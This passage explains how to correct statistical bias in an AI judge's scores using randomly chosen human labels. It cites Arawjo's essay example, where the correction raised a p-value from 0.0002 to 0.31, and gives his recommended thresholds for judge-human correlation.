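The pairs that people label must be chosen at random because the method assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error on the other pairs. If the judge errs mainly on long answers and people label only short ones, the correction will be close to zero and the bias will remain. Arawjo also warns against adjusting the judge's instructions on the pairs used for the correction, since the judge would then look more accurate on those pairs than on the rest. The human labels must also be accurate, because the method takes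 them as correct.

In Arawjo's essay example, applying the correction with 30 human-scored essays per topic raised the p-value from 0.0002 to 0.31. When he repeated the analysis 300 times, each with a random choice of essays, the corrected test was significant 5% of the time.

The judge's benefit depends on the squared correlation between its scores and people's. Arawjo recommends a value of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. Even at 0.4, with 30 human labels and 300 judged items, the judge adds only as much as about 17 more human labels would. For an experiment with a few dozen pairs, having people label them all is simpler.
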